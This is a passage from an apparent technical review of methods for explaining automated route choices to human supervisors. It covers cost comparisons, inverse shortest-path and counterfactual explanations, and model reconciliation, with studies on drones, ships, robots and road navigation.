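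This correction works well when the breach is an accident, but badly when a supervisor draws route C, because the breach is why the program did not choose C. The program would report that C was not feasible, but it would not name the constraint. It would then replace C with a route that skirts the closed zone and explain why that route is worse than B. It should name the closed zone first, then offer the substitute. Drawing is also slow. Brandão and colleagues consider setting points by hand unsuitable for fast-paced missions, and a pilot with dozens of flights in the air would rarely have time for it.

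Naming a street or waypoint is quicker. One example question in the multi-robot questionnaire was why a robot had not passed a particular point. A program can answer this by planning again with that point as a requirement, but a place name can fit more than one route. Suppose routes A and C both pass the railway station before they separate, and the supervisor asks, "Why not past the station?" The best permitted route past the station is A, so the system answers that A passes homes. A supervisor who meant C doesn't learn that C is closed, and may order the drone onto it because it avoids the homes.

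A list of alternatives removes this ambiguity and takes one click, but its usefulness depends on which routes the designer includes. A planner that deletes forbidden links before it searches will never produce C, so a list of its next-best routes would include A but omit C, the route that most needs explaining. One remedy is to run the search again without the constraints and add the result to the list, clearly marked as closed.

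The system can also guess which alternative the supervisor has in mind. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot asked "why did you choose the orange?" could take the other fruit on the table as the alternatives. For a drone, the obvious guess is the shortest route on the map, which is A. That guess suits a supervisor who thinks only about distance, but one who knows about the homes and not the closure is more likely to expect C. A good guess therefore requires some knowledge of the supervisor's mental model, and Brandão and colleagues warn that this is hard to obtain in motion planning.

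Wang and colleagues propose a much simpler model of the user. For each action, their program keeps a list of the actions the user would expect next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the program explains it and then adds it, assuming the user will expect it from then on. A drone with this program would explain only its first turn towards the river. If it turned to avoid homes on Monday and a closed zone on Thursday, the supervisor would hear only Monday's reason. The program can also detect that a turn would surprise the supervisor, but not which route the supervisor expected instead.

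Guessing the alternative also takes that choice away from the supervisor, and the ship officers in the study by Jose and colleagues wanted to make it themselves. A sensible compromise may be to guess but name the guessed alternative in the answer, as in "B rather than A, because A crosses a kilometre of homes." A supervisor who was thinking of C can then see the wrong guess and correct it.

### When a drone owes an explanation

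Designers can settle some of this before the first flight by asking future supervisors. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, wrote 17 questions for people who plan emergency missions with several drones. Four concern explanations:

1. In which concrete situations would people need the drone to explain itself?
2. Why is an explanation necessary at that point? The behaviour may be unexpected, for instance.
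3. What information should it contain, such as the drone's current task, goals or reasons?
4. When might a person override the decision after hearing the explanation, and what form would the override take?

The researchers developed the questions alongside DroneResponse, a system they were designing with firefighters and other emergency services. In one of their examples, a drone is searching for someone who has fallen overboard. A drone with a low battery normally flies back to its launch point. If it has found the victim and no other rescuer is near, the system cancels the return, and the drone eventually lands on the water and serves as a beacon. An operator who sees that it hasn't turned back needs to know that this is deliberate, and may have good reasons to order it home anyway.

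The evidence for the method is thin so far. The group tried it on a firefighting mission but answered the questions itself, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. The trial shows that the questions can be answered, but not that they lead to better explanations. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a later version of DroneResponse in which the drones give explanations without being asked, because missions leave operators little time for questions.

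For the clinic delivery, the fourth question is the most useful because it ties an explanation's content to what the supervisor is allowed to do. If the operator lets supervisors fly over homes for an urgent package, the answer to "why not A?" should include how much time A would save. Nobody in the office can open the closed zone, so the answer to "why not C?" should include when the closure ends and who could grant an exception.

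## Answering by comparing the costs of two routes

If the drone was free to fly the route the supervisor expected, the planner rejected that route because its total was higher. A program can turn the planner's arithmetic into an answer in four steps:

1. Split each route's total into its separate costs.
2. Subtract one route's costs from the other's.
3. Pick the differences worth mentioning.
4. Convert them into units the supervisor uses.

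For the clinic delivery, the first two steps give:

| Cost | Route A | Route B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 lower |
| Homes | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 higher |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 higher |

The separate differences always add up to the difference between the totals:

total(A) − total(B) = 1 × (4.0 − 5.2) + 2 × (1.0 − 0) = −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8

If the planner searched properly, no permitted foil can have a lower total cost than the chosen route. A negative sum, such as the −0.6 for C, therefore means that something other than cost explains the choice.

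The last two steps take more judgement. A planner with fifteen cost terms produces fifteen differences, most of them too small to matter, and "2.0 for homes" means little to a pilot. A better answer would be "A is 1.2 km shorter, but it crosses 1 km of homes, which the operator counts as 2 km of extra flying." The pilot can check that reasoning quickly. A comparison of totals, such as "path A takes 30 seconds, B takes 35", would give no reasons.

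The program must also select which points along the route to explain. A drone following a river makes many small turns, few of which need explaining. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) proposes explaining only "critical states", where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. For the clinic delivery, that would be the point where routes A and B separate.

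### A ship's avoiding manoeuvre

Jose and colleagues applied the whole procedure to their ship planner. The planner suits the method because its cost function adds up seven costs, so the program can extract each one separately. The ship follows the best candidate manoeuvre for five seconds, and then the planner runs again.

The program compares the proposed manoeuvre with two alternatives. The first is to carry on as the autopilot intended. The second has a feature that a navigator might have in mind, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. The program uses the candidate with the lowest total among those with that feature, so if the feature is a turn to port, it compares the proposal with the best one available. In the study, the researchers picked the feature for each encounter themselves.

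For each foil, the program reports only the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre improves most. To help an officer picture the difference, it expresses collision risk as the distance at which the two vessels would pass, and compliance as the number of the relevant collision regulation. A text template turns the result into a short sentence beside the map.

Officers need time to read the explanation, so the program simulates the next stretch of the voyage in five-second steps. Before the ship reaches the first point where the planner would depart from the autopilot's course or speed, the program shows the explanation for that point.

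Four experienced officers watched videos of four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre proposed in each. All four officers accepted it in the first two encounters. Only one accepted it in the third, in which two vessels approached head-on, and three accepted it in the fourth.

The three participants who declined the planner's choice in the third trial wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision regulations. Their objection was reasonable, and better wording would not have answered it, because the planner could not call another ship and so generated no options that relied on radio agreement. A cost comparison can cover only the options that the planner generated. One participant said, though, that the alternatives helped in deciding to accept the manoeuvre in that trial.

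The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that they contained enough information to make a decision. Their ratings also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer had paid little attention to the explanation of the first encounter because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought explanations would help when several ships were involved and might shorten reaction times, which is an argument for giving them on demand. One officer also criticized the choice of foil, seeing little use in alternatives that slow the ship down because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

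Every trial included explanations, and the researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the study cannot show whether explanations improved decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because of their novelty. The simulated vessel was an agile eight-metre boat, and one participant expected comparisons to matter more on large ships, which respond slowly and make a poor choice harder to correct.

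### What the chosen route does worse

Jose and colleagues' rule of reporting only the largest improvement keeps the message short, but it leaves out everything the chosen route does worse. For the clinic delivery, it gives "B avoids 1 km of homes." That is faithful, but a pilot with an urgent package also needs to know that A is 1.2 km shorter. The message would be the same whether B were 0.1 km or 1.9 km longer than A, so the pilot cannot tell how close the decision was.

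The rule can even give a reason too weak to justify the choice. Suppose the planner also counts noise near schools, and a detour adds 2.5 for distance while saving 2.0 for homes and 1.0 for noise. The rule gives only the homes as the reason, but a saving of 2.0 does not outweigh the extra 2.5. One remedy is to keep adding advantages, largest first, until together they outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the answer would need to include both homes and noise, and ideally the extra distance.

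Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, present both sides of the tradeoff between two routes. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which an action can have more than one outcome.) Their example is a robot that delivers a package inside a building while trying to minimize travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, which depends on how much it drives through private areas.

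Their program finds its own foils. For each cost in turn, it sets a target better than the chosen route's figure and plans again, keeping the overall cost as low as possible. The resulting routes are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other route improves on one of their costs without making another worse. If the target is only slightly better, the new route may be so similar to the chosen one that the user learns nothing from it.

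The explanation then follows a fixed pattern, stating what the robot would gain and lose by taking the other route and concluding that the gain is not worth the loss. If no route could improve on the chosen one for some measure, the program reports that instead. For the clinic delivery, setting a target of less distance produces route A, and the drone could explain that A would save 1.2 km but cross 1 km of homes. If the target were less distance over homes, the program would report that no route can improve on B, which crosses none.

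A supervisor cannot determine the exact weight from the closing judgement, "not worth it", or from watching the flight. Adding the operator's figure would make the weight clear in a few words.

### An experiment with good and bad plans

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on a task similar to a supervisor's. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven whose answers showed that they had not understood the task. Each participant received a price list that put a dollar value on every second of travel time, every collision and every unit of intrusiveness, then judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available at those prices. Half of the plans in the pool were the best available, and the robot had computed the others with different weights.

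A control group of 49 participants saw the plan on a map with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations that compared the plan with one to three alternatives.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are not probabilities, so this does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The regression behind the figure implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

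| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was the best one | 68% | 89% |
| The plan was not the best one | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people judged the bad plans slightly less accurately than chance. They had the plan's figures and a price list, but nothing to compare it with, and tended to approve it. They were just as confident about the bad plans as about the good ones (p = 0.89 for the difference). Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also added 1.72 to a combined score from −4 to +4, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones.

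This is much stronger evidence than the ship study offers, because some of the plans were bad and the explanations helped people reject them. However, the experiment does not show which part of the explanation helped. Participants could use a calculator, so someone who saw an alternative's figures could work out its total cost and find that it was lower. The sentences about gains and losses may have added little. The experiment also differs from real supervision, since a drone pilot has no exact list of costs to check a route against, and no participant had to watch 31 other robots at the same time.

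### Turning numbers into words

Some systems describe differences in everyday language instead of numbers. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot that navigates an office building one move at a time. The robot scores each possible move from 0 to 10 on a range of considerations, such as getting closer to the target, and makes the move with the highest total. To answer "why not do something else?", WHY compares the chosen move with the alternative on each consideration, discards the small differences and describes the rest in a sentence.

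Korpan and colleagues illustrate the method with these scores:

| Consideration | Chosen move | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Follow well-used paths | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | +3 |

The program answers that the alternative would have led somewhere new, but the robot felt "slightly more strongly" about the chosen move because it leads closer to the target. The two considerations in this answer come to +9 and −10, which on their own would favour the alternative, even though the answer sounds sensible and includes both a gain and a loss. The planner's choice depended on two small differences that the program discarded. A program that drops small differences should therefore check that the remaining ones still favour the planner's choice.

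The evaluation could not have revealed this because it measured speed, variety and readability, but not whether people understood the robot any better. Across 230 simulated trips, the program took less than three milliseconds per explanation on average, and a standard formula put the text at about a US sixth-grade reading level.

A year later, Korpan and Epstein (2018), in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, went from explaining single moves to explaining whole routes. Their program, Why-Plan, assumes that the person and the robot have different objectives, such as "take the shortest path" and "avoid crowds". It plans one route for each objective, then scores both routes on each objective. In their worked example, the robot's route is 9.6 units worse than the person's on the person's objective and 6,729 units better on the robot's. Why-Plan uses preset ranges to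 convert these figures into words, and the robot explains that there may be a "somewhat shorter" way but that its own is "a lot less crowded".

This reads well and directly answers a person who was thinking of the shortest path. But the robot's planner combines crowding with distance, so the 6,729 reflects both. The drone has the same problem. B beats A by 0.8 under its full objective, after the planner subtracts the extra distance. A program that treated 0.8 as the benefit to the homes would understate that benefit, which is 2.0. A program that names a single factor should therefore report the separate cost for that factor.

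Why-Plan took an average of 4.9 milliseconds to produce each explanation in simulation, again without human participants. Its larger weakness is that it assumes the robot and the person have the same information about distances and crowds. Korpan and Epstein acknowledge that a supervisor who doesn't know about a crowd may have the same objective as the robot and still expect a different route.

Another option is to show the comparison as a chart. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, developed a "Comparator Display" for US Army crews who supervise robotic combat vehicles. Each route has its own symbol, and each column stands for one criterion, such as fuel use, radio signal or avoidance of possible roadside bombs. A higher symbol means the route does better on that criterion. Even if the planner used only one criterion to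 find a route, the display shows how every route does on all of them, so a crew can see how the safest route compares with the others on fuel use.

In a multiple-choice test of the vehicle's goals and reasoning, all but one participant did better with the display than with the standard interface. The test did not measure whether crews then chose better routes. Perelman and colleagues also describe earlier work by Behymer and others, in which people compared plans on specific criteria faster with this kind of plot than with a chart or matrix. That plot put every criterion on a scale from 0 to 100. A common scale makes it easy to see which route is better on each criterion, but it hides the size of the difference. Route A might score 100 for distance and route B 0, even if their lengths differ by only 1.2 km.

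The same project also tested a more basic improvement, which was to show participants the planned route. The standard interface only drew a line between start and destination, so participants had to guess the vehicle's path. Seeing the planned route made their predictions more accurate in nearly all trials. Crews need to see the route before an explanation of its costs can help them much.

### When the outcome is uncertain

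A planner often has to choose a route before all the costs are known. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a rescue helicopter will force a drone on route B to fly 2 km further. B's expected total cost is then 5.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.4, below A's 6.0. If the detour happens, however, B's total is 7.2, and a supervisor looking back would conclude that A was the better choice.

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, address this with a simulated search for a missing person. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the planner cannot observe everything that matters, such as where the person is.) The robot earns 500 points for finding the person and 3 for visiting a place that the user has marked. The user draws another route, and the program works out how much of each feature both options would deliver on average, over every place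 where the person might be:

| | Marked place | Missing person | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's choice | 0.036 | 0.731 | 365.6 |
| User's route | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150.1 |

The last column is the sum of each figure multiplied by its points. This breaks the total into costs as before, but with averages instead of known amounts. The robot almost never visits the marked place because the search is worth so much more.

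In the run that prompted the question, the user's route would have scored 334 points against the planner's 270, because it happened to lead to the person sooner. But the user could draw that route only after learning where the person was. Comparing just these two results would make the planner's choice look like a mistake. The expected scores show that the choice was good given the information the planner had, which a supervisor needs to know before deciding whether to overrule it next time.

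The comparison is a little unfair to the user. The planner's choice is a strategy that responds to each new observation, while the program treats the user's route as a fixed list of moves. A real searcher who caught sight of someone would turn towards them. Kraske and colleagues recognise that part of the gap between 0.731 and 0.296 comes from fixing the moves in advance, not from the route itself.

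Their suggested wording, that the planner's choice finds the person "about twice as often", also needs care. Their formula gives less weight to later events, so the figures reflect both how often and how soon the robot finds the person. They left the translation into plain language to future work and did not test the explanations on users.

### Where cost comparison breaks down

The method needs costs that a program can separate, and some planners don't have them. For example, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate costs for homes or distance. A program could score the network's routes on those costs afterwards, but the explanation would describe the routes, not why the network chose one over another.

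Even an explicit formula may not give separate amounts for distance and crowding. Suppose the operator multiplied distance by a crowding factor instead of adding a penalty, with a factor of 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The totals would be unchanged, at 4.0 × 1.5 = 6.0 and 5.2 × 1 = 5.2, but the amount due to each would depend on the order of the calculation. Starting from B and changing the distance first, A saves 1.2 on distance and adds 2.0 for crowding. Changing the crowding first, A adds 2.6 for crowding and saves 1.8 on distance. Both orders give an overall difference of 0.8, and nothing in the formula favours either. An accurate explanation would give the two factors and the totals, without attributing a particular amount to crowding.

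Some costs are easy to separate but have no meaningful unit. Travel time is measured in minutes, but an intrusiveness score of 7 means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the scale was defined. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore describe how often each level of intrusiveness occurs, such as "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations". A drone operator that uses a noise score could similarly report how many gardens the drone passes at low height. This makes the cost understandable, but it does not show how many gardens the drone must avoid to justify flying an extra kilometre.

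That exchange rate is the weight, and the supervisor may well ask why a kilometre over homes should count as two extra kilometres of flying rather than one or ten. Sometimes the operator can point to a risk assessment. Often an engineer chose the weight by adjusting it until the routes looked sensible. In that case, comparing A with B can't justify the weight, because the comparison already depends on it.

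The program can still show how much the choice depends on the exact figure. It chooses B at any figure above 1.2, so if everyone at the operator would set the figure between 1.5 and 5, they would agree on the route even if they disagreed about the number. If some of them would set it at 1, the pilot has found a disagreement about policy that the operator has to settle.

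## Answering with the facts that caused the detour

A comparison of totals shows the supervisor the figures that led the planner to choose route B over route A. A *counterfactual explanation* instead describes a change in the situation that would have changed the planner's choice. If h kilometres of route A pass over homes, its total is 4.0 + 2h, which is lower than B's 5.2 only if h is less than 0.6. So when the supervisor asks "Why not A?", the drone can answer, "I would take A if less than 0.6 km of it passed over homes, but 1.0 km does."

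The supervisor can check this answer against what is actually on the ground. Suppose the city demolished half of the houses under A last month and nobody updated the map. Only 0.5 km of homes remain, so A's true total is 5.0 and the drone should take A. The comparison of the routes' totals contains the same information, but a busy pilot would have to do the algebra to find it.

A would also be the best route if it were shorter than 3.2 km, or if B were longer than 6.0 km, but nobody can move the depot or the river. The designer therefore has to decide which facts the program may change, and the program looks for the smallest change to those facts that would make A the best route.

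### The inverse shortest path problem

An ordinary planner starts from the cost of every link and finds the best route. The *inverse shortest path problem* starts from a route, here the foil, and asks which link costs would make it the best while staying as close as possible to the real ones. Write c for what a link adds to a route's total now, and c′ for what it would add after the change:

minimise the sum of |c′ − c| over all links

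so that total′(foil) ≤ total′(r) for every other route r, and c′ ≥ 0 for every link

This is easy with three routes to a clinic. But a ten-by-ten-block district has 184,756 routes from one corner to the opposite one, even counting only routes that never turn away from the goal, and each route adds a condition.

A different set of conditions avoids listing the routes. The program gives every point i on the map a number d(i), which stands for the lowest total at which the vehicle can reach it. It then requires:

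d(j) − d(i) ≤ c′(i→j) for every link

d(j) − d(i) = c′(i→j) for every link on the foil

Adding up these differences along any route cancels the intermediate values and leaves d(goal) − d(start). Every route's total is therefore at least this amount, and the foil's total equals it, so no route has a lower total than the foil. The problem now has one condition per link and is a *linear programme*, meaning that the unknowns appear only in simple sums. Standard software solves large problems of this kind quickly.

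The solution may still be useless as an explanation. "Link 417 should have a weight of 3.1 instead of 3.9" is not a fact about the world, and a supervisor could not check it.

### Adding rival routes one at a time

*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) tied the link costs to facts that people can see. Its example is an imagined robot that runs errands across a campus in Barcelona. The robot's map divides the ground into polygons labelled "easy" (flat ground) or "hard" (stairs and the edges of obstacles), and a metre of hard ground counts as eight metres of easy ground. To explain a route, the program may change only the labels, and it tries to change as few as possible. When a user asks why the robot walked around a building, the answer highlights two staircases that would have to be easy ground for it to take a different route.

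A label is either easy or hard, with nothing in between, and this makes the problem much slower to solve. With every condition included from the start, it had 3,814 whole-number unknowns and 33,707 conditions, and each question took more than a minute. Brandão and colleagues' faster method considers only the rival routes that matter:

1. Find the cheapest route on the real map and put it on a list of rivals.
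2. Find the fewest label changes that make the foil at least as cheap as every rival on the list.
3. Apply those changes to the real map and find the cheapest route again.
4. If that route is the foil, the changes are the explanation. If not, add the route to the list and return to step 2.

The clinic delivery shows why one rival may not be enough. Suppose the map also has a route D along the far bank of the river, with a total of 5.5, and the supervisor asks about A. The program starts with B as the only rival. To close the 0.8 gap between them, it can remove 0.4 km of homes from A or add 0.4 km of homes under B. Suppose it adds them under B. A and B now tie at 6.0, but D has a lower total than both, so the program adds D to the list of rivals. Putting enough homes under both rivals would take 0.65 km. Removing 0.4 km of homes from A is the smallest change that lets A match or beat both.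 A then ties with B at 5.2 and would win with any fewer homes.

The researchers put ten questions to the program on a map with 4,935 points. For comparison, they ran a search that starts from the real map and tries label changes one after another. These are four of the ten results:

| Labels to change | Search | All conditions at once | One rival at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 77 s | 0.5 s |
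| 6 | 55 s | 68 s | 0.5 s |
| 14 | 2,950 s | 82 s | 0.5 s |
| 37 | over an hour | 84 s | 1.6 s |

The search was slightly faster for very short answers, but its running time grew so steeply that it was useless for longer ones. The incremental method never needed more than four rounds. For some foils no relabelling works, usually because the route is far too long. The program then explains a similar route that relabelling could make the planner choose.

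### One explanation or all of them

Many questions have several equally short answers. One question about the campus had 22 such answers, each with 37 changes. The clinic delivery also has more than one, since the program could also remove 0.25 km of homes from A and add 0.15 km under B.

Brandão and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing all of them. Their 19 participants each had more than a year's experience with planning algorithms. They saw a map whose colours stood for different speeds, guessed which of two paths was faster, and then saw the right answer with an explanation. They did this six times on each of two maps, with a different kind of explanation on each map. They also rated their confidence that they could change the map to get the path they wanted.

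| Explanation | Median share of correct guesses | Median confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two travel times only | about 65% | 3 |
| One smallest set of changes | 80% | 6 |
| Every smallest set of changes | about 65% | 5.5 |

People who saw every smallest set, sometimes as many as 27, guessed no better than people who saw only travel times. Brandão and colleagues suspect that so many alternatives overwhelmed them. Yet this version had the highest median satisfaction rating, so a designer who relied on those ratings might have chosen it.

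The experiment had only 12 or 13 people for each kind of explanation, and the researchers reported no significance tests. They also compared map changes with a pair of travel times alone, which is a weak baseline. A breakdown of the costs, like those in the previous section, might have done much better.

If the supervisor should see only one explanation, the program needs a way to choose it. A sensible rule would be to prefer changes on the route the supervisor asked about. "A would win with fewer homes under it" answers the question more directly than "A would win if people built houses on the river bank".

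### Streets, pavements and open country

Alsheeb and Brandão's *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* applied the inverse method to roads in 2023. Their program can change whether a stretch of road is closed, one-way or congested, and can also change its speed limit. Each change counts equally, and a template turns the result into a sentence with street names. In a test in central London, the program attributed a long detour to the closure of Endell Street and a one-way section of Long Acre.

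The program can also answer "why not through this point?" As with the railway station earlier, several routes may fit the question. The simple approach is to find the shortest route through the point and explain why it wasn't chosen. In one London example, this explanation took 11 changes, all to one-way streets. Alsheeb and Brandão's fuller method keeps trying other routes through the same point and saves the shortest explanation it has found. After 20 seconds, it had found one with four changes. The simple approach could answer only 71 of 100 questions that the fuller method answered within five minutes.

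One of those four changes is odd. The program reported that the user's route was rejected partly because the Strand "is not closed to traffic". Closing the Strand would have removed a faster alternative, but few drivers would accept an open road as a reason for a detour. The program counts changes, so it treats this one as equal to reopening a closed street. Alsheeb and Brandão did not test the explanations on drivers, who might have objected.

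A change to a rival route is a more useful explanation when somebody can make that change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) gives a small example in which a planner wants to keep traffic out of a city centre, and the best way is to waive the toll on a road that bypasses it. That answer would help a transport authority, but not a driver.

More recently, PEER (2025), a European project whose organisers included the city of Amsterdam, ran a competition to explain routes to wheelchair users. In its example, a shorter route would have been best if one segment had been a little wider. The *rules and guidelines* let competing programs change a pavement's width, a kerb's height or a path's type, and gave them five minutes per question.

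*Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) describes an entry that also adds rival routes until the foil is the shortest. It took 9.0 seconds on average, against 118.8 for the next fastest entry, but ranked fourth for solution quality. This may be because it had to match the user's route exactly, while the competition accepted a close match, which can require fewer changes. On the 25 practice questions, most answers needed between 120 and 500 rival routes, though one needed 10,832. An average of nine seconds is acceptable for planning a trip, but slow for a pilot who gets a new route every 22 seconds.

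Off-road, the relevant facts are slopes and ground conditions. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024), from Graz University of Technology, combines the inverse method with data on terrain, elevation and what the robot can handle. It reports that a short user study supported the explanations.

### Why today's route is different

Drivers often have no particular alternative route in mind and wonder why the app is sending them a different way today. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of traffic conditions that accounts for such a detour. In one example, a street fair has closed streets 20 blocks away, outside the map area on the driver's screen. A driver who cannot see the reason for the detour may ignore the detour and end up in the closed streets. Many other roads may be slow at the same time, but most don't affect this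 trip.

In the model, every road has a travel time ℓ when traffic flows freely and a longer time u in current traffic. A closed road has an extremely large u. A set of roads counts as an explanation if the current route would still be the fastest with current traffic on those roads and free-flowing traffic on all the others. The ideal explanation is the smallest such set.

Finding the smallest such set is hard because the task includes, as a special case, shortest-path interdiction, in which an attacker with a limited budget blocks links to make the shortest route as long as possible. That problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If a well-known conjecture in computer science is true, even finding a set close to the smallest is hard.

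Schild and colleagues therefore solve an easier version, in which a road can keep part of its delay. Each road gets a travel time w between ℓ and u:

minimise the sum of τ × (w − ℓ) over all roads

so that ℓ ≤ w ≤ u for every road

d(j) − d(i) ≤ w(i→j) for every road

d(j) − d(i) = w(i→j) for every road on today's route

The conditions on d are the same as in the inverse problem, with today's route in place of the foil. The number τ is the weight given to each minute of delay that the explanation uses. If τ is 1/(u − ℓ), a road's full delay adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is roughly the number of delayed roads in the explanation. To make the computation faster, the researchers used whole-number weights in their experiments. They gave a lower weight per minute to the roads that traffic slows the most, which steers the program towards major blockages. They call the solution a *simple valid explanation*.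 It is valid because every travel time lies between the free-flowing and the current one, and simple because the sum is as low as possible.

Suppose, for example, that ten parallel streets lead to a bridge. Each street takes 49 minutes when clear and 51 in traffic, and so does the bridge. A separate road goes directly from start to finish in 100 minutes. Without traffic, the route over the bridge is faster, at 98 minutes. In today's traffic it takes 102, so the vehicle uses the direct road.

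To explain this, the program has to add at least 2 minutes to every route over the bridge. It could add the delay to each of the ten streets, for a total of 20 minutes, or to the bridge alone, for a total of 2. With every added minute weighted equally, it chooses the bridge, which is also the reason a local driver would give. In a real example from Seattle, the program attributes a long detour along I-90 to traffic on the Route 520 bridge.

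Schild and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that lists every delay on the normal route, replans with those delays, and repeats this until today's route comes out best. They used road maps of Washington State, with 7.4 million road segments, and the German state of Baden-Württemberg, with 6.4 million. For each state they drew 100 random trips in each of three distance ranges, from 1–3 miles up to 80–120 miles, and added 100 trips around Seattle.

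To create detours with a known cause, the researchers closed a stretch of the best route and found the next best route, repeating this in some tests until they had made nine closures. They dropped up to a quarter of the trips in a set, for reasons such as closures cutting off the destination. When the other roads on these routes were clear, both methods named only closed roads. The researchers then doubled the normal travel time on every open road to create irrelevant delays across the map. The simple valid explanations still named only closed roads on every trip with one closure, and on 93.5% to 100% of trips with nine, depending on the set. With these added delays, the simpler method never named only closed roads, because it lists every delay it finds.

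The researchers also tested milder delays, adding 10% to the travel times on the best route and repeating this nine times. The explanations then typically contained 7% to 11% of the segments on the delayed routes. That could still be too many to read out on a long trip, so a program would have to group them under the name of a road or bridge. Schild and colleagues suggest listing street names or passing the segments to a language model.

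The method is fast enough for live use, taking 50 milliseconds per trip around Seattle when the program searches only the relevant part of the map. The evaluation found that the explanations are short and mostly name the right roads. It had no human participants, so it did not test whether drivers understand the explanations or make better choices with them.

An explanation that gives only the smallest set of facts sufficient to cause a detour could mislead a supervisor. Suppose two separate jams block the usual road, and either would be enough to cause the detour. The explanation includes only one, so the supervisor waits for that jam to clear, then finds that the vehicle still takes the detour because of the other. A program could catch this by planning the route again without the jam it named. If the route stays the same, the explanation should include the second jam too.

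For the clinic delivery, the drone would normally fly C. The closed zone on C is temporary, while the homes under A are there every day. The simple valid explanation for B is therefore the closed zone alone, which is what a supervisor used to seeing the drone fly C needs to know.

### Starting from what the supervisor believes

A supervisor who has never seen the drone fly C may be missing different facts. *Model reconciliation* starts from the supervisor's mental model and adds true facts, such as "A crosses 1 km of homes", until the planner's route is the best one in that model too. The inverse method starts from the planner's map and makes hypothetical changes until the foil is the best route, which gives explanations such as "A would win if it crossed less than 0.6 km of homes".

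The facts to supply depend on what the supervisor already knows. A supervisor who knows about either the homes or the closure of C needs to hear only the other fact. One who knows neither needs both, because a supervisor told only about the homes would expect C instead of B.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), distinguish four kinds of explanation:

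- *Model patch.* The system reports every difference between its map and the supervisor's, including a new crane on the other side of the city.
- *Plan patch.* It reports only differences that affect the actions in its plan. This shows that the drone can fly B, but not that B is better than A or C.
- *Minimally complete.* It gives the fewest facts that make its plan the best one in the supervisor's mental model.
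- *Minimally monotonic.* It gives the fewest facts that will keep the plan looking best whatever the supervisor learns later. A minimally complete explanation can fail here, because a fact that explains tomorrow's route may make today's look wrong again.

The researchers tested the approach in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which a robot enters a damaged building and a commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some paths, and others have opened. To learn how people would explain a route, the researchers first asked 22 people to play the robot and mark changes on the commander's map. The 12 who could mark as much as they wanted mostly reported every difference. The other 10, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

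Participants were more convinced that such map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with the alternatives. This suggests that a good answer would give both the missing fact and its effect on the totals, as in "A crosses 1 km of homes, which makes it 0.8 worse than B."

In a second study, 27 people played the commander. They looked at the robot's plan on their outdated map and decided whether it was the best plan or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 if they asked for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

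The result is weaker than it sounds, because whenever the robot gave a complete explanation, the right answer was that its plan was the best. Anyone who simply believed the robot would have done well. The study also had no comparison group that received no explanations. The plan patches provide better evidence, because on some maps they showed only that the plan would work, and people generally recognised this.

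The same study compared explaining a surprising route with flying the expected one. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed none, but their cost was 16, almost three times that of the best plans. Reading two or three facts seems worthwhile to avoid that increase. People still asked for an explanation of about a third of the expected plans, perhaps because checking a route by eye is hard and a mistake carried a larger penalty than asking.

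Model reconciliation requires the system to know what the supervisor believes. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had drawn both maps. A drone operator could start with what the supervisor's display shows, since a closed zone missing from the screen is probably missing from the supervisor's mental model too. It is less safe to assume that the supervisor has noticed every zone on the screen, especially with dozens of flights to watch.

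### When the planner is guessing

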